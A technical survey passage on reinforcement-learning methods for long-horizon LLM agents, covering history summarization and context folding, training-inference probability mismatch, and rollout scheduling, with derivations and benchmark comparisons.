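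The same method could test the effect of history length. Researchers would train copies of one model with different numbers of past turns, then test every copy with both short and long histories. If the copies trained on long histories did worse even when tested with short ones, the long inputs would have harmed learning itself. If they did worse only when tested with long ones, the main problem would be reading long histories when choosing an action. The current observation in each game would have to include all the information needed to act. Otherwise, agents with short histories would lack facts they needed, and the comparison would mix the harm from extra text with the benefit of remembering.

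## Training experiments that shorten the history

Developers can also keep the history short during training, so that the model never reads 150,000 tokens at once. Usually, the model writes a summary when its history reaches a set length, then continues from the summary. Every later action depends on what the summary kept, so training also needs to assign credit for writing it.

### One episode in several segments

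Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, derived the policy gradient for such an episode. When the history passes a threshold, the software adds an instruction to summarise it. The model writes a summary, and the software replaces everything except the task with that summary. Suppose this happens at turns $t_1, \ldots, t_I$, and set $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{I+1} = T$. The episode then consists of $I+1$ segments. In segment $i$, the model sees

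$$h_t = (x, S_{i-1}, a_{t_{i-1}+1}, o_{t_{i-1}+1}, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $S_{i-1}$ is the summary that ended the previous segment (the first segment has none).

The probability of the episode is still a product of the model's outputs and the environment's responses. A summary is a model output, so it has its own factor in the product. The rule that puts the summary in place of the old history is fixed and doesn't contain $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient, as the environment's probabilities do. Grouping the remaining terms by segment gives

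$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{i=1}^{I+1} \; \sum_{t=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

In every segment except the final one, the model's last output is a summary. Each segment is structured like an ordinary short episode, so existing training software can process the segments separately and add their gradients.

The same final reward $R$ multiplies every term. A summary written at turn 25 becomes more probable if the episode succeeds at turn 100, and later turns can improve the summary only through this shared reward. With a full history, the gradient for a late action also passes through the model's processing of the early text, but with summaries it goes back no further than the latest one.

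Suppose the model in the earlier example of a 100-turn coding agent writes a 1,500-token summary after turns 25, 50 and 75. The longest history falls from 150,000 tokens to 39,000, and the total across all turns falls from about 7.6 million to 2.2 million. The summaries make up 13% of the tokens the model writes. A fact from turn 3 can influence turn 90 only if all three summaries keep it or the agent looks it up again.

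### Context management as part of the environment

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses a more general formulation, in which everything outside the model's own generation belongs to the environment, including the software that shortens the history. The next input can be any function of the current input, the model's output and the tool result. Each training sample pairs one input, exactly as the model received it, with the output the model produced. The model needs no information about whether the software extended, truncated or rewrote the input. *ContextPilot* (2026), whose agent can search, delete and summarise parts of its context with tools, also trains on each intermediate version of the context as a separate sample.

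The gradient is the same as Lu and colleagues', because it is still a sum over outputs, each conditioned on its actual input. MiniMax's method lets it train agents whose internal workings it can't see, since it only has to record the requests they send to the model. But many samples repeat the same early text, so MiniMax merges their shared beginnings and processes those only once.

If a fixed rule or a separate model shortens the history, any mistakes are part of the environment, so the trained model can learn to work around them but not to prevent them. If the trained model writes the summary itself, the summary is an ordinary sample and can receive credit.

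### SUPO

Lu and colleagues built a training method, SUPO, on their formula. It works like GRPO, with eight rollouts per task, and gives every token in every segment of a rollout the same advantage.

The advantage comes from comparing whole rollouts. Treating each segment as a separate member of the group instead weakens the credit for long successes. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed with three segments each, and the other six fail with one segment each. Comparing rollouts gives the successes an advantage of +1.62 and the failures −0.54, whereas comparing segments gives +0.96 and −0.96, because half of the 12 segments count as successes. In the experiments, comparing segments lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

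SUPO also leaves out rollouts that reach the limit on turns or summaries without answering, because training would otherwise penalise their summaries, even good ones. When Lu and colleagues included these rollouts, the agent learned to finish within one segment, and the success rate of rollouts that did use a summary fell to zero. GRPO discourages late actions in long searches for a similar reason.

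The first test was CodeGym, where an agent solves programming problems by calling supplied functions step by step. With a window of 4,000 tokens and up to eight segments, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 47.7% of 128 problems. The same model trained with GRPO on full histories of up to 32,000 tokens solved 44.5%, or four fewer problems. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 36-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% with three segments of 64,000 tokens, compared with 39.0% after GRPO training with a single window of that size. The gap is about two standard errors on 100 questions. However, the full-history agent could use only a third as much text, and it averaged 6.7 tool calls, compared with 19.2 for SUPO. Much of the gain may therefore come from room for more searches.

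The agent trained with at most two summaries per episode, but its accuracy rose to 60.0% when Lu and colleagues allowed many more in testing.

SUPO generalises an idea from *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). A model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each one. Training applies the reward for the final answer to every overwrite. With a window of 8,000 tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.5% on questions about 7,000-token documents and 71.1% at 3.5 million tokens. On one retrieval test with 512,000 tokens, it scored 94.5% after training, while an untrained model using the same procedure scored 17.2%. A fact in the middle of that document has to stay in memory through about 50 overwrites, so even a 1% chance of losing it each time would remove it in about 40% of cases. The trained model's score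 shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model what to keep. But the model knew the question from the start and only had to read, whereas an agent has to guess what information it will need for later actions.

### Context-Folding

A summary triggered by context length can interrupt a subtask. Context-Folding, which the search comparison included as FoldAgent, lets the model choose where to compress. The model can call one tool to start a branch for a subtask and another to end the branch and return a short message. The software then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the main thread, keeping only the request and the returned message.

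Sun and colleagues found that an outcome reward didn't teach the agent to use branches well. After ordinary GRPO training, the main thread on BrowseComp-Plus was almost twice as long as before (22,285 tokens against 12,195), and the agent finished within its limits less often. Their method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds a penalty $Q_{i,t}$ to the reward for individual tokens and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

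$$\tilde{R}_{i,t} = \min\left(1, \max(0, R_i + Q_{i,t})\right), \qquad A_{i,t} = \frac{\tilde{R}_{i,t} - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards before any penalty.

The penalty is −1 for work left in the main thread once that thread fills more than half the context window, and −1 for a failed tool call. If another model judges that a branch strays from its subtask, every token in that branch gets a penalty of −0.2. Because the adjusted reward can't go below zero, the penalties have no effect in failed episodes. In a group of eight episodes with two successes, a penalty of −1 turns a successful episode's advantage of +1.62 into −0.54 for the penalised tokens, so training can discourage badly organised turns even when the episode succeeds.

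FoldGRPO shortened the main thread to 7,752 tokens and raised the share of BrowseComp-Plus episodes that finished within their limits from 81% to 94%. The table compares agents built on the same 36-billion-parameter model. The shortened histories fit in a 32,000-token window, and each agent could use about 327,000 tokens in total.

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | BrowseComp-Plus, trained | SWE-bench Verified, untrained | SWE-bench Verified, trained |
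|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Branches, GRPO | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Branches, FoldGRPO | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, agents with the full history scored clearly higher than those with shortened histories. With GRPO, the shortened-history agents gained more than twice as many points as the full-history agents, and the two finished with roughly similar scores. The larger gain may have come from a cleaner training signal in short inputs. It may also be that these agents started lower because the model had never practised branching or continuing from summaries. The similar final scores fit the second explanation at least as well.

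The branching agent trained with FoldGRPO answered 12 more of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions than the full-history agent and solved 3 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified coding tasks. With GRPO alone, it answered 4 more questions and solved 5 fewer tasks, so most of FoldGRPO's lead came from the added penalties. The full-history agent was trained without equivalent penalties, although the one for failed tool calls could have been applied to it too. The best-supported benefit of branching is similar performance with a tenth of the working context.

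### CompactionRL

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents to summarize their history, and the method is used to train GLM-5.2. The model writes a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context window remain. The software keeps the two latest turns word for word and allows at most three summaries per episode. CompactionRL uses PPO with a critic instead of comparing rollouts in a group, because the other rollouts would be out of date by the time the slowest one finished.

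PPO estimates an advantage by adding up the critic's prediction errors from each token onwards, with later errors counting for less. When the software processes segments separately, it places the final reward at the end of every segment. An early segment then appears to be as close to the outcome as the last one and receives too much credit. CompactionRL corrects this by multiplying the advantage of token $i$ in segment $s$:

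$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

Here $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model generates in later segments, and $\gamma\lambda$ is the factor, slightly below 1, by which PPO already discounts each later token.

Li and colleagues tested models with 30 and 106 billion parameters, using windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens. The table gives success rates on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged over three evaluation runs.

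| Training | Summaries in testing | SWE-bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 50.5 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | No | 52.5 | 58.3 | 16.9 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | Yes | 48.2 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens masked | Yes | 54.5 | 64.5 | 12.4 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

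In the fourth row, the model practises continuing from summaries but gets no direct training in writing them, because the training software ignores the summary tokens. This produced about 70% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified but essentially none on Terminal-Bench. The summaries also became shorter during training, whereas they grew longer and more detailed when their tokens counted.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote summaries for the untrained 30-billion-parameter agent. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on the summariser, although the agent needed only about one summary per episode. The best outside summariser helped nearly as much as CompactionRL training did.

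For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the larger model on full histories, using PPO in a 160,000-token window. It scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench when tested in the same window. CompactionRL scored 2.4 and 4.1 points higher, or about five and four tasks, but it could use up to 320,000 tokens in total. When the researchers gave the CompactionRL model a 160,000-token window without summaries, its SWE-bench score fell to 61.8%, below the full-history model's. Some of what it had learned was therefore specific to working from summaries.

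The three methods compare with trained full-history agents as follows.

| Method and test | Working context | Total length | Score | Full-history score | Full-history length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO, CodeGym | 4K | 32K | 47.7 | 44.5 | 32K |
| SUPO, BrowseComp-Plus | 64K | 192K | 53.0 | 39.0 | 64K |
| Context-Folding, BrowseComp-Plus | 32K | 327K | 62.0 | 54.0 | 327K |
| Context-Folding, SWE-bench Verified | 32K | 327K | 58.0 | 57.4 | 327K |
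| CompactionRL, SWE-bench Verified | 80K | 320K | 66.4 | 64.0 | 160K |
| CompactionRL, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 80K | 320K | 26.2 | 22.1 | 160K |

Shortening the history never lowered the final score, and scores improved more on search tasks than on coding tasks. The experiments give only weak evidence that a shorter history makes training itself more effective, because each comparison also changed something else, such as the total length allowed, the number of tool calls or the reward.

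### FoldAct's criticism

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that methods like SUPO are wrong to treat a summary as an ordinary action. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they get only about 10% of the gradient, although everything afterwards depends on them. Summaries also become the model's later inputs, so each update changes the next version's inputs. A slightly worse model writes worse summaries, which lead to worse actions and further bad updates. Shao and colleagues call this self-conditioning, but it is a different problem from the one Sinha and colleagues studied, in which models repeat their past errors. Shao and colleagues also object to the computation needed to process a different input at almost every turn.

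FoldAct has a remedy for each problem:

- It calculates separate losses for summaries and actions. Summaries have their own reward of +0.2 when the task succeeds, and a penalty of −0.2 when the model summarises before it has found any information.
- It adds a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the model's output probabilities given the short history and given the full one: $\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t^{\text{full}})\right)$.
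- It trains on a random half of the turns in each episode.

Any agent influences what it sees next, for example by choosing which file to open, so Shao and colleagues' claim that policy gradients assume inputs that don't depend on the policy is too strong. Lu and colleagues' derivation requires only a fixed rule for producing the next input, and replacing the history with the summary is such a rule. Summarizing is still risky in practice, because one bad summary can change the entire input, while one bad tool call usually adds a little text.

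The experiments support the consistency loss to some extent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model stayed stable with the loss but became unstable without it, collapsing at step 173 after the model had begun to produce long, repetitive text. But the echo trap produced similar collapses in agents that wrote no summaries, so the collapse alone doesn't show what caused it. Li and colleagues trained their smaller model for 180 steps without a consistency loss, and it still improved. Adding the loss raised exact matches from 26.7% to 29.5% on one question-answering test but lowered them from 29.2% to 29.0% on another.

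Shao and colleagues never compared separate losses with a single one, so FoldAct's experiments don't test whether summaries get too little gradient. *CompactionRL* has more direct evidence. Giving every token equal weight was enough to improve the summaries. When Li and colleagues instead gave every segment equal weight, so that each token of a short summary counted for more, the larger model's scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, almost exactly their levels before training. Equal weighting of segments also favours episodes with more summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving summary tokens more weight, but it doesn't support the idea that summaries need it. FoldAct's summary reward adds little information, because it gives good and bad summaries in a successful episode the same bonus.

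Training on half the turns took 98 seconds per step, compared with about 4,850 for full-context training, which also ran out of memory. On five web-search benchmarks, the scores were within about 2.5 points of those from training on every turn. Adding the consistency loss raised the time to 934 seconds per step. The loss also requires the model to process the full history during training, which becomes harder as episodes get longer.

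### State blocks and preserved reasoning

*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based software, instead of summaries written by the model, to track an agent's progress. At each turn, the model receives the task, the current observation, the previous turn and a small state block. In ALFWorld, the block includes the target object, whether the agent is holding it and which places the agent has checked. The model learns the general procedure first from successful examples and then through reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for completing the subgoals that the software tracks.

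An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way succeeded on 89.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 76.8% of WebShop tasks. Its average ALFWorld input was 180 tokens, compared with 1,320 for a prompted agent with the full history. Xie and colleagues compare the model with prompted agents and other published methods, but not with a full-history agent trained the same way. Its success rates are similar to those of the best published methods, so its clearest advantage is the shorter input.

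Without the state block, the trained model's success on WebShop fell from 76.8% to 61.2%. Designing a good block also takes work. When GPT-5.4 wrote the tracking software and reward rules, the model did almost as well after learning from examples as it did with the hand-written version (61.2% against 62.2%), but reinforcement learning then raised its success only to 65.8%. With the hand-written block, reinforcement learning reached 72.2% even with a reward for the final result alone. The automatically written rules may therefore have left out something the agent needed or rewarded the wrong behaviour. Tracking software also suits tasks where developers can list the important facts in advance, which is much harder for open-ended coding or research.

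For coding tasks, by contrast, GLM-5's developers keep the model's reasoning from earlier turns in the history, so it can build on earlier conclusions instead of working them out again. MiniMax made a similar choice for M2, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports gains from it. Keeping the reasoning also simplifies training, because as long as the software only adds text, each input contains the previous one and the whole episode is a single segment. Deleting old reasoning after every turn breaks the episode into almost as many segments as it has turns.

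Keeping earlier reasoning preserves its mistakes along with its useful conclusions. In Xia and colleagues' pruning experiment, deleting older reasoning made a search agent lose track of its progress but also made it less likely to give up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how reliable the earlier reasoning was.

### When a summary drops a fact

The harm from omitting a fact depends partly on whether the agent can recover it. A coding agent that loses a file's contents can recover them in a few turns by reopening the file, but it can't easily recover its reason for rejecting an earlier fix unless it wrote that down. Images are especially hard to summarise because, as *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) points out, details of layout or spatial relations may become important again. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the older details stay in a separate record that the agent can consult after compaction. This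 prevents permanent loss, but the agent still has to detect that something is missing.

An outcome reward can teach a model to keep such a fact if its summaries vary. Suppose 10% of the summaries for a task keep the fact, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. The average success rate is 24%, so episodes that keep the fact score 36 percentage points above average. Over many rollouts, training will favour those summaries. But if rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, 43% of groups will contain no summary with the fact, and that rises to 92% if only 1% of summaries keep it. If the model never keeps the fact, comparing rewards can't show that the omission matters, however many rollouts fail. The model could still learn from other tasks to keep facts of this kind.

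Even when the summaries vary, the reward doesn't indicate which fact is missing, because every sentence in a summary gets the same credit. The later turns don't show what was lost either, because the shortened history no longer contains it. If the agent finds the fact again and succeeds, a reward for success alone is the same as if the summary had kept it. MiniMax's additional reward for finishing quickly could expose some of these omissions, since looking things up again takes time.

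Training improves what summaries keep. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the untrained and trained models both opened an article whose list of co-authors contained the answer, but only the trained model's summary kept the names. In another, the models compared pairs of students' heights. The untrained model's summary recorded only how many matching pairs it had found, while the trained model's also recorded which pair to compare next. That pair is consistent with the summary's running count, although the summary misstates the last pair compared.

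Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 for CompactionRL and 3.30 for a model trained without compaction (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.42). Accuracy about the task's requirements improved by 0.33 points, but the record of past failures improved by only 0.10. Poor summaries often gave the wrong reason for a failed test, described an outdated state of the code or marked the task as finished too early. One summary listed an old database error as current although a later test had passed. The agent kept trying to fix the error and failed the task.

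A critic could help find these mistakes. If its estimate of the expected reward drops sharply when a summary replaces the full history, the summary has probably omitted something important. CompactionRL doesn't make this comparison, because it processes segments separately and ends each one with the final reward instead of the critic's estimate for the next segment. A critic given only the new summary might not detect the omission, so it would probably need the full history as well.

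FoldAct's consistency loss already compares the model's output probabilities under the short and full histories. A large difference could mark a turn where the missing text mattered, and training software could use it to penalise the summary directly, though Shao and colleagues don't use it this way. The signal would fail if the model overlooked a missing fact even in the full history, and it could penalise useful omissions, such as leaving out failed attempts that the agent would otherwise repeat. A restart test like Pakhomov and Nijkamp's would compare how often the agent succeeds with and without the fact in its summary. This would be more reliable but take more compute.

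## Reports from large training runs on mismatched histories

The policy gradient pairs each action with the history the model had when it chose that action. Large training runs only approximate this, because one program generates the rollouts and another computes the gradients. Generation software such as vLLM is fast but discards the intermediate values that gradients require, so developers use separate training software such as Megatron. Both programs load the same weights but can give the same token slightly different probabilities after the same history.

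This is rollout-training mismatch, which *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Even the same program may give different results when run twice. In *HARTS*, Meng, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a faster way to train on rollouts with shared histories. Its outputs differed from those of the ordinary software about as much as two runs of the ordinary software differed from each other.

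### How small differences multiply

Let $y_k$ be the $k$th token the model generates in an episode, and $c_k$ everything before it. The importance ratio that corrects for the mismatch at this token is

$$r_k = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}(y_k \mid c_k)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}(y_k \mid c_k)} = e^{\delta_k}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the gap between the two log-probabilities. For a whole episode of $n$ generated tokens, the ratios multiply and the gaps add up:

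$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k = \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\right)$$

Tool results drop out, because their probabilities don't depend on the model.

A steady gap of 0.001 in log-probability changes the probability of one token by a factor of 1.001, which is negligible. Over 10,000 tokens the gaps add up to 10, which gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Independent errors that average about zero partly cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, so a typical factor is about 2.7.

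| Generated tokens | Factor from a steady gap of 0.001 | Typical factor from independent errors of 0.01 | Effective sample size with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 10 trillion | 5.7 | 5% |

The last row has as many generated tokens as the 100-turn coding agent in the earlier example. The effective sample size is the share of a large batch that would be equally informative if every episode had the same weight. For normally distributed errors, it is $e^{-s^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sum.

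A sequence-level correction multiplies the whole episode's update by the product of its per-token ratios. In principle this removes the bias, but the weights of long episodes become so uneven that a few of them dominate the update. Episodes of different lengths also get very different weights. If the training software consistently gives each sampled token a log-probability 0.001 lower than the sampling software does, a 1,000-token episode gets a weight of 1/2.7 and a 10,000-token episode gets 1/22,000.

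A token-level correction multiplies each token's update by that token's ratio alone. The weights stay close to 1, so they add little variance, but some bias remains. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that the ratio corrects the choice of the next token after a given history, but not how often that history occurs. If a slightly different probability at turn 3 leads an agent to open a different file, the action at turn 90 may follow a history that the training version of the model would rarely have produced. Developers often cap the token ratios as well, which further reduces the variance but adds more bias.

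Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps, three times per setting. With closely matched software and current weights, the model solved 46.5% of the test puzzles. When the generating software used low-precision arithmetic, the model solved 26.4% without a correction and 43.2% with capped token ratios. When the software kept generating with the initial weights, the model solved 0.2% without the correction and 20.9% with it. The gap between training and generation caused by low-precision arithmetic stayed about the same size throughout training, whereas the gap caused by outdated weights grew with each update. Outdated weights are a particular concern for agents, whose rollouts can take hours.

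### A controlled test of the mismatch

Training can collapse for many reasons, so a large run that fails doesn't show that mismatch was the cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this more cleanly by comparing vLLM, on mathematics problems, with generating software built to match the training software's log-probabilities bit for bit. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the matched run reached 0.753.

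The average gap per token in these experiments was small, but the largest gaps in a batch came close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in the token's probability. In one example, the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break.

With GRPO, the training software needs each token's old probability to compute the importance ratio. It can recompute that probability or take it from the generating software. Neither choice prevented the decline in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Recomputing treats the tokens as if the training software had sampled them. Using the generating software's probabilities avoids that error, but the gradient still improves the model as the training software computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the generating software. In a small test of the update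 direction, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none in the matched setup.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generating software and 0.01 in the training software, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. One such token changes the episode's ratio by a factor of 40, as much as a steady gap of 0.001 over 3,700 tokens.

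### Token selection in GLM-5

Rounding can do more damage when it changes which part of the history a model attends to. GLM-5's sparse attention uses an indexer to select 2,048 past tokens for each new one. In a long history, many tokens may have nearly equal scores near the cut-off, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones the indexer selects. If the generation and training software select different tokens, the training software computes the gradient for an action using a partly different history from the one used to generate it.

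The fast selection operator in the generating software was non-deterministic, so it could return different selections for the same scores. *GLM-5* reports that non-deterministic operators caused performance and entropy to drop sharply after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. PyTorch's standard operator was slightly slower but deterministic, and training with it was stable. It removes one source of disagreement between the two programs, though they can still compute slightly different scores and so may make different selections.

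A more direct solution would be to record every selection during the rollout and reuse it in training. Developers do something similar for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (eight in MiniMax's M2). Recording 2,048 positions per token takes far more space. At four bytes per position, the 150,000-token history in the earlier example would need about 1.2 gigabytes per layer. GLM-5's developers rejected this approach because of the storage and communication it would need.

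They also froze the indexer during reinforcement learning to speed up training and avoid instability. The rest of the model kept learning, so it could use the selected tokens better and restate important facts where the indexer was likely to select them. But training could not adjust the indexer's rule for scoring past tokens. If that rule scores a certain kind of early detail too low, every rollout may miss it.

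Unfreezing the indexer would help only indirectly, because it learns to match the main attention's weights, not to earn rewards. Rewards could change those weights, and the indexer could then learn to match the new ones. A frozen indexer cannot adapt this way, so it keeps only what it learned earlier from long documents and synthetic agent episodes.

### Re-tokenised histories

The two programs can also receive different tokens, because the same text can often be split in more than one way. For example, a model might generate "unfinished" as "un" and "finished", while the tokenizer encodes the whole word as a single token. If the generating software returns only text and the training software tokenizes it again, the update may apply to a token the model never chose. Changes in whitespace, special markers or where the text was cut off can also shift the boundaries between actions, so that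 an advantage is applied to the wrong tokens.

Agents are especially prone to this problem because their software parses and reformats text at every turn. GLM-5's developers put a gateway between the agents and the model to record the exact token IDs of every request and output, and training uses those IDs directly. *GLM-5* calls this critical for training in which generation and updates run at the same time.

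For agent tasks, the developers also excluded any token whose ratio fell outside a set band. They accepted some bias by taking the old probabilities directly from the rollout, because the weights could change several times during one episode and storing every version was impractical.

*GLM-5* doesn't compare results with and without the gateway or the band. Such a report can show that a problem occurs at full scale and that a run with certain safeguards succeeded, but not how much each safeguard contributed or whether a simpler one would have worked. The token-selection finding is stronger because the developers compared operators, more than one non-deterministic version failed, and the failure came within a few steps. But they published no training curves for the comparison and don't say how many runs it included, so the size of the effect is unknown.

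### Sparse rollouts for a model with full attention

*Sparrow* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger, deliberate mismatch. The team generated rollouts with sparse attention, which is faster, and used them to train the same model with full attention. The model therefore attended to only part of the history during generation that it attended to during training.

They measured how closely the two agreed at each token by the overlap of their probabilities:

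$$\alpha = \sum_v \min\left(p(v), q(v)\right)$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $p$ is the full-attention distribution, and $q$ is the sparse-attention distribution. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on rollouts of up to 37,000 tokens. Training was stable when each new token could attend to 4,096 earlier ones, but collapsed when it could attend to only 2,560. The average overlaps were 0.977 and 0.968, respectively. Most tokens had an overlap above 0.999 in both cases, so the researchers looked at the fifth percentile, the overlap that 5% of tokens fall below. It fell as the text grew longer, so they held it constant by letting the model attend to more tokens later in each rollout. Training was stable when the fifth percentile was at least about 0.86, but not at the lower levels they tried. The threshold was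 similar for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and training at 0.86 also worked for a 14-billion-parameter model and on coding problems.

This supports the claim that rare, badly mismatched tokens matter most, but it doesn't fully separate their effect from that of the average mismatch, which was also about 40% higher in the run that collapsed (0.032) than in the stable one (0.023). A sharper test would hold the average constant and change only how the mismatch is spread across tokens.

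In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on sparse rollouts failed because those rollouts solved fewer problems. They generated 16 sparse rollouts per problem and trained on the 8 with the highest rewards. The average reward rose above that of full-attention rollouts, but the trained model still did worse, so accurate rollouts are not enough. However, this selection also removes failures. If at least 8 of the 16 attempts succeed, all the selected ones have the same reward and GRPO gets no outcome signal from them, which could explain part of the poor result.

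Training with full attention on rollouts of up to 37,000 tokens also crashed unless the researchers capped the token ratios. The rollouts were single answers to mathematics problems, and nobody has established a similar threshold for agents with tool results in their histories.

### How long episodes drop out of training

Scheduling can change which histories a model learns from even when every token matches in both programs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that agent rollouts take from seconds to hours. If the training software uses them strictly in the order they started, one slow rollout can delay the rest. If it uses whichever finish first, early batches contain mostly short, easy tasks, and the hard ones are concentrated in later batches. MiniMax attributes unstable updates to this uneven order.

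MiniMax's compromise is a sliding window over the queue, typically covering 30% of it. With 1,000 rollouts waiting, the training software can take any finished one, but only from the oldest 300. The window advances only after the software has used the rollouts at the front, so training can use at most 299 later episodes before it has to wait for a slow one. MiniMax reports that this kept the mix of tasks close to what strict ordering would give and greatly reduced idle time, but it gives no measurements. The report therefore shows that the method was workable in MiniMax's system, but doesn't show that it made the agent better.

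Waiting for a long episode to finish keeps it in the data, but the weights that generated it become outdated. GLM-5's developers discarded any rollout that began too many versions ago. If the generating software received new weights every 15 minutes and the limit were four versions, most episodes longer than about an hour would be discarded, however good they were. The developers also excluded rollouts in which the environment crashed, which is sensible because the model wasn't at fault. But if each turn has a 0.1% chance of a crash, this removes about 10% of 100-turn episodes and 33% of 400-turn ones.

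A turn limit can also penalize a long rollout that would have succeeded. Suppose two of eight rollouts would succeed, one after 90 turns and the other after 110. Without a limit, GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. If the software stops every rollout at 100 turns and scores unfinished ones as failures, the shorter success gets +2.65 and the longer one gets −0.38, which discourages 100 turns that were leading to a solution. Leaving out the unfinished rollout, as SUPO does, avoids the penalty, but the model learns nothing from that rollout.

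MiniMax also raised the maximum context length in stages, so the first stages couldn't include the longest episodes. This lets the model train on short tasks first, but a model can then finish training with far less experience of acting late in a long history than you'd expect from its context window.

### One update at two million tokens

Memory is another reason to leave long histories out. Training normally stores intermediate values for every token to compute gradients later, and a group of rollouts multiplies the amount. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids most of this storage. The system processes a shared prompt once without keeping the values needed for gradients, and saves only what later tokens need to attend to it. It then processes the answers one at a time, adds up their gradients and updates the model once.

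GLM-5.2 ran on 32 graphics processors with a prompt of exactly 2,097,152 tokens, twice the model's native limit. The saved prompt data took up 186 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The model generated two answers of five tokens each, "Answer: 2" and "Answer: 4", which received rewards of −1 and +1. The first took 31 minutes, nearly all of it spent processing the prompt, and the second took 31 seconds. The system then made one update.

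Most of the model stayed frozen, including its original weights, the router and the sparse-attention indexer. Only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, could change. Part of the gradient was also missing. If $z(\theta)$ is the saved prompt data and $\ell$ the training loss, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta, z(\theta)) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

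LongStraw computes only the first term, so training can change how the answer's tokens use the saved history, but the answer's reward provides no gradient for how the model encoded that history. For an agent, the update could improve how the model at turn 100 looks up a fact from turn 3, but not how it encoded turn 3.

A single update with two five-token answers shows that the computation fits on the hardware, but not that a model can learn from histories of this length. The researchers didn't measure whether the model's performance improved. A completed run also doesn't show that the system worked correctly. In an earlier version, each processor held 65,536 tokens of the prompt and selected its 2,048 tokens from that share alone, and the system never combined most of the gradients properly, yet the run finished on all 32 processors.

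In a separate run with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4.5-million-token prompt, the researchers reused the same saved prompt data through eight updates. The original weights had produced this data, so the updated model was using a history encoded by an older version. The researchers measured the effect of this reuse at a million tokens, with artificial rewards. After one update, log-probabilities differed from those with a freshly processed prompt by an average of 0.014 per token. After four updates, the average difference was 3.1, equivalent to a factor of 23 in the probability of a single token. But reprocessing the 4.5-million-token prompt took 4.9 hours, and the rest of each update took 68 minutes, so keeping the history current would have made every update more than five times as long.
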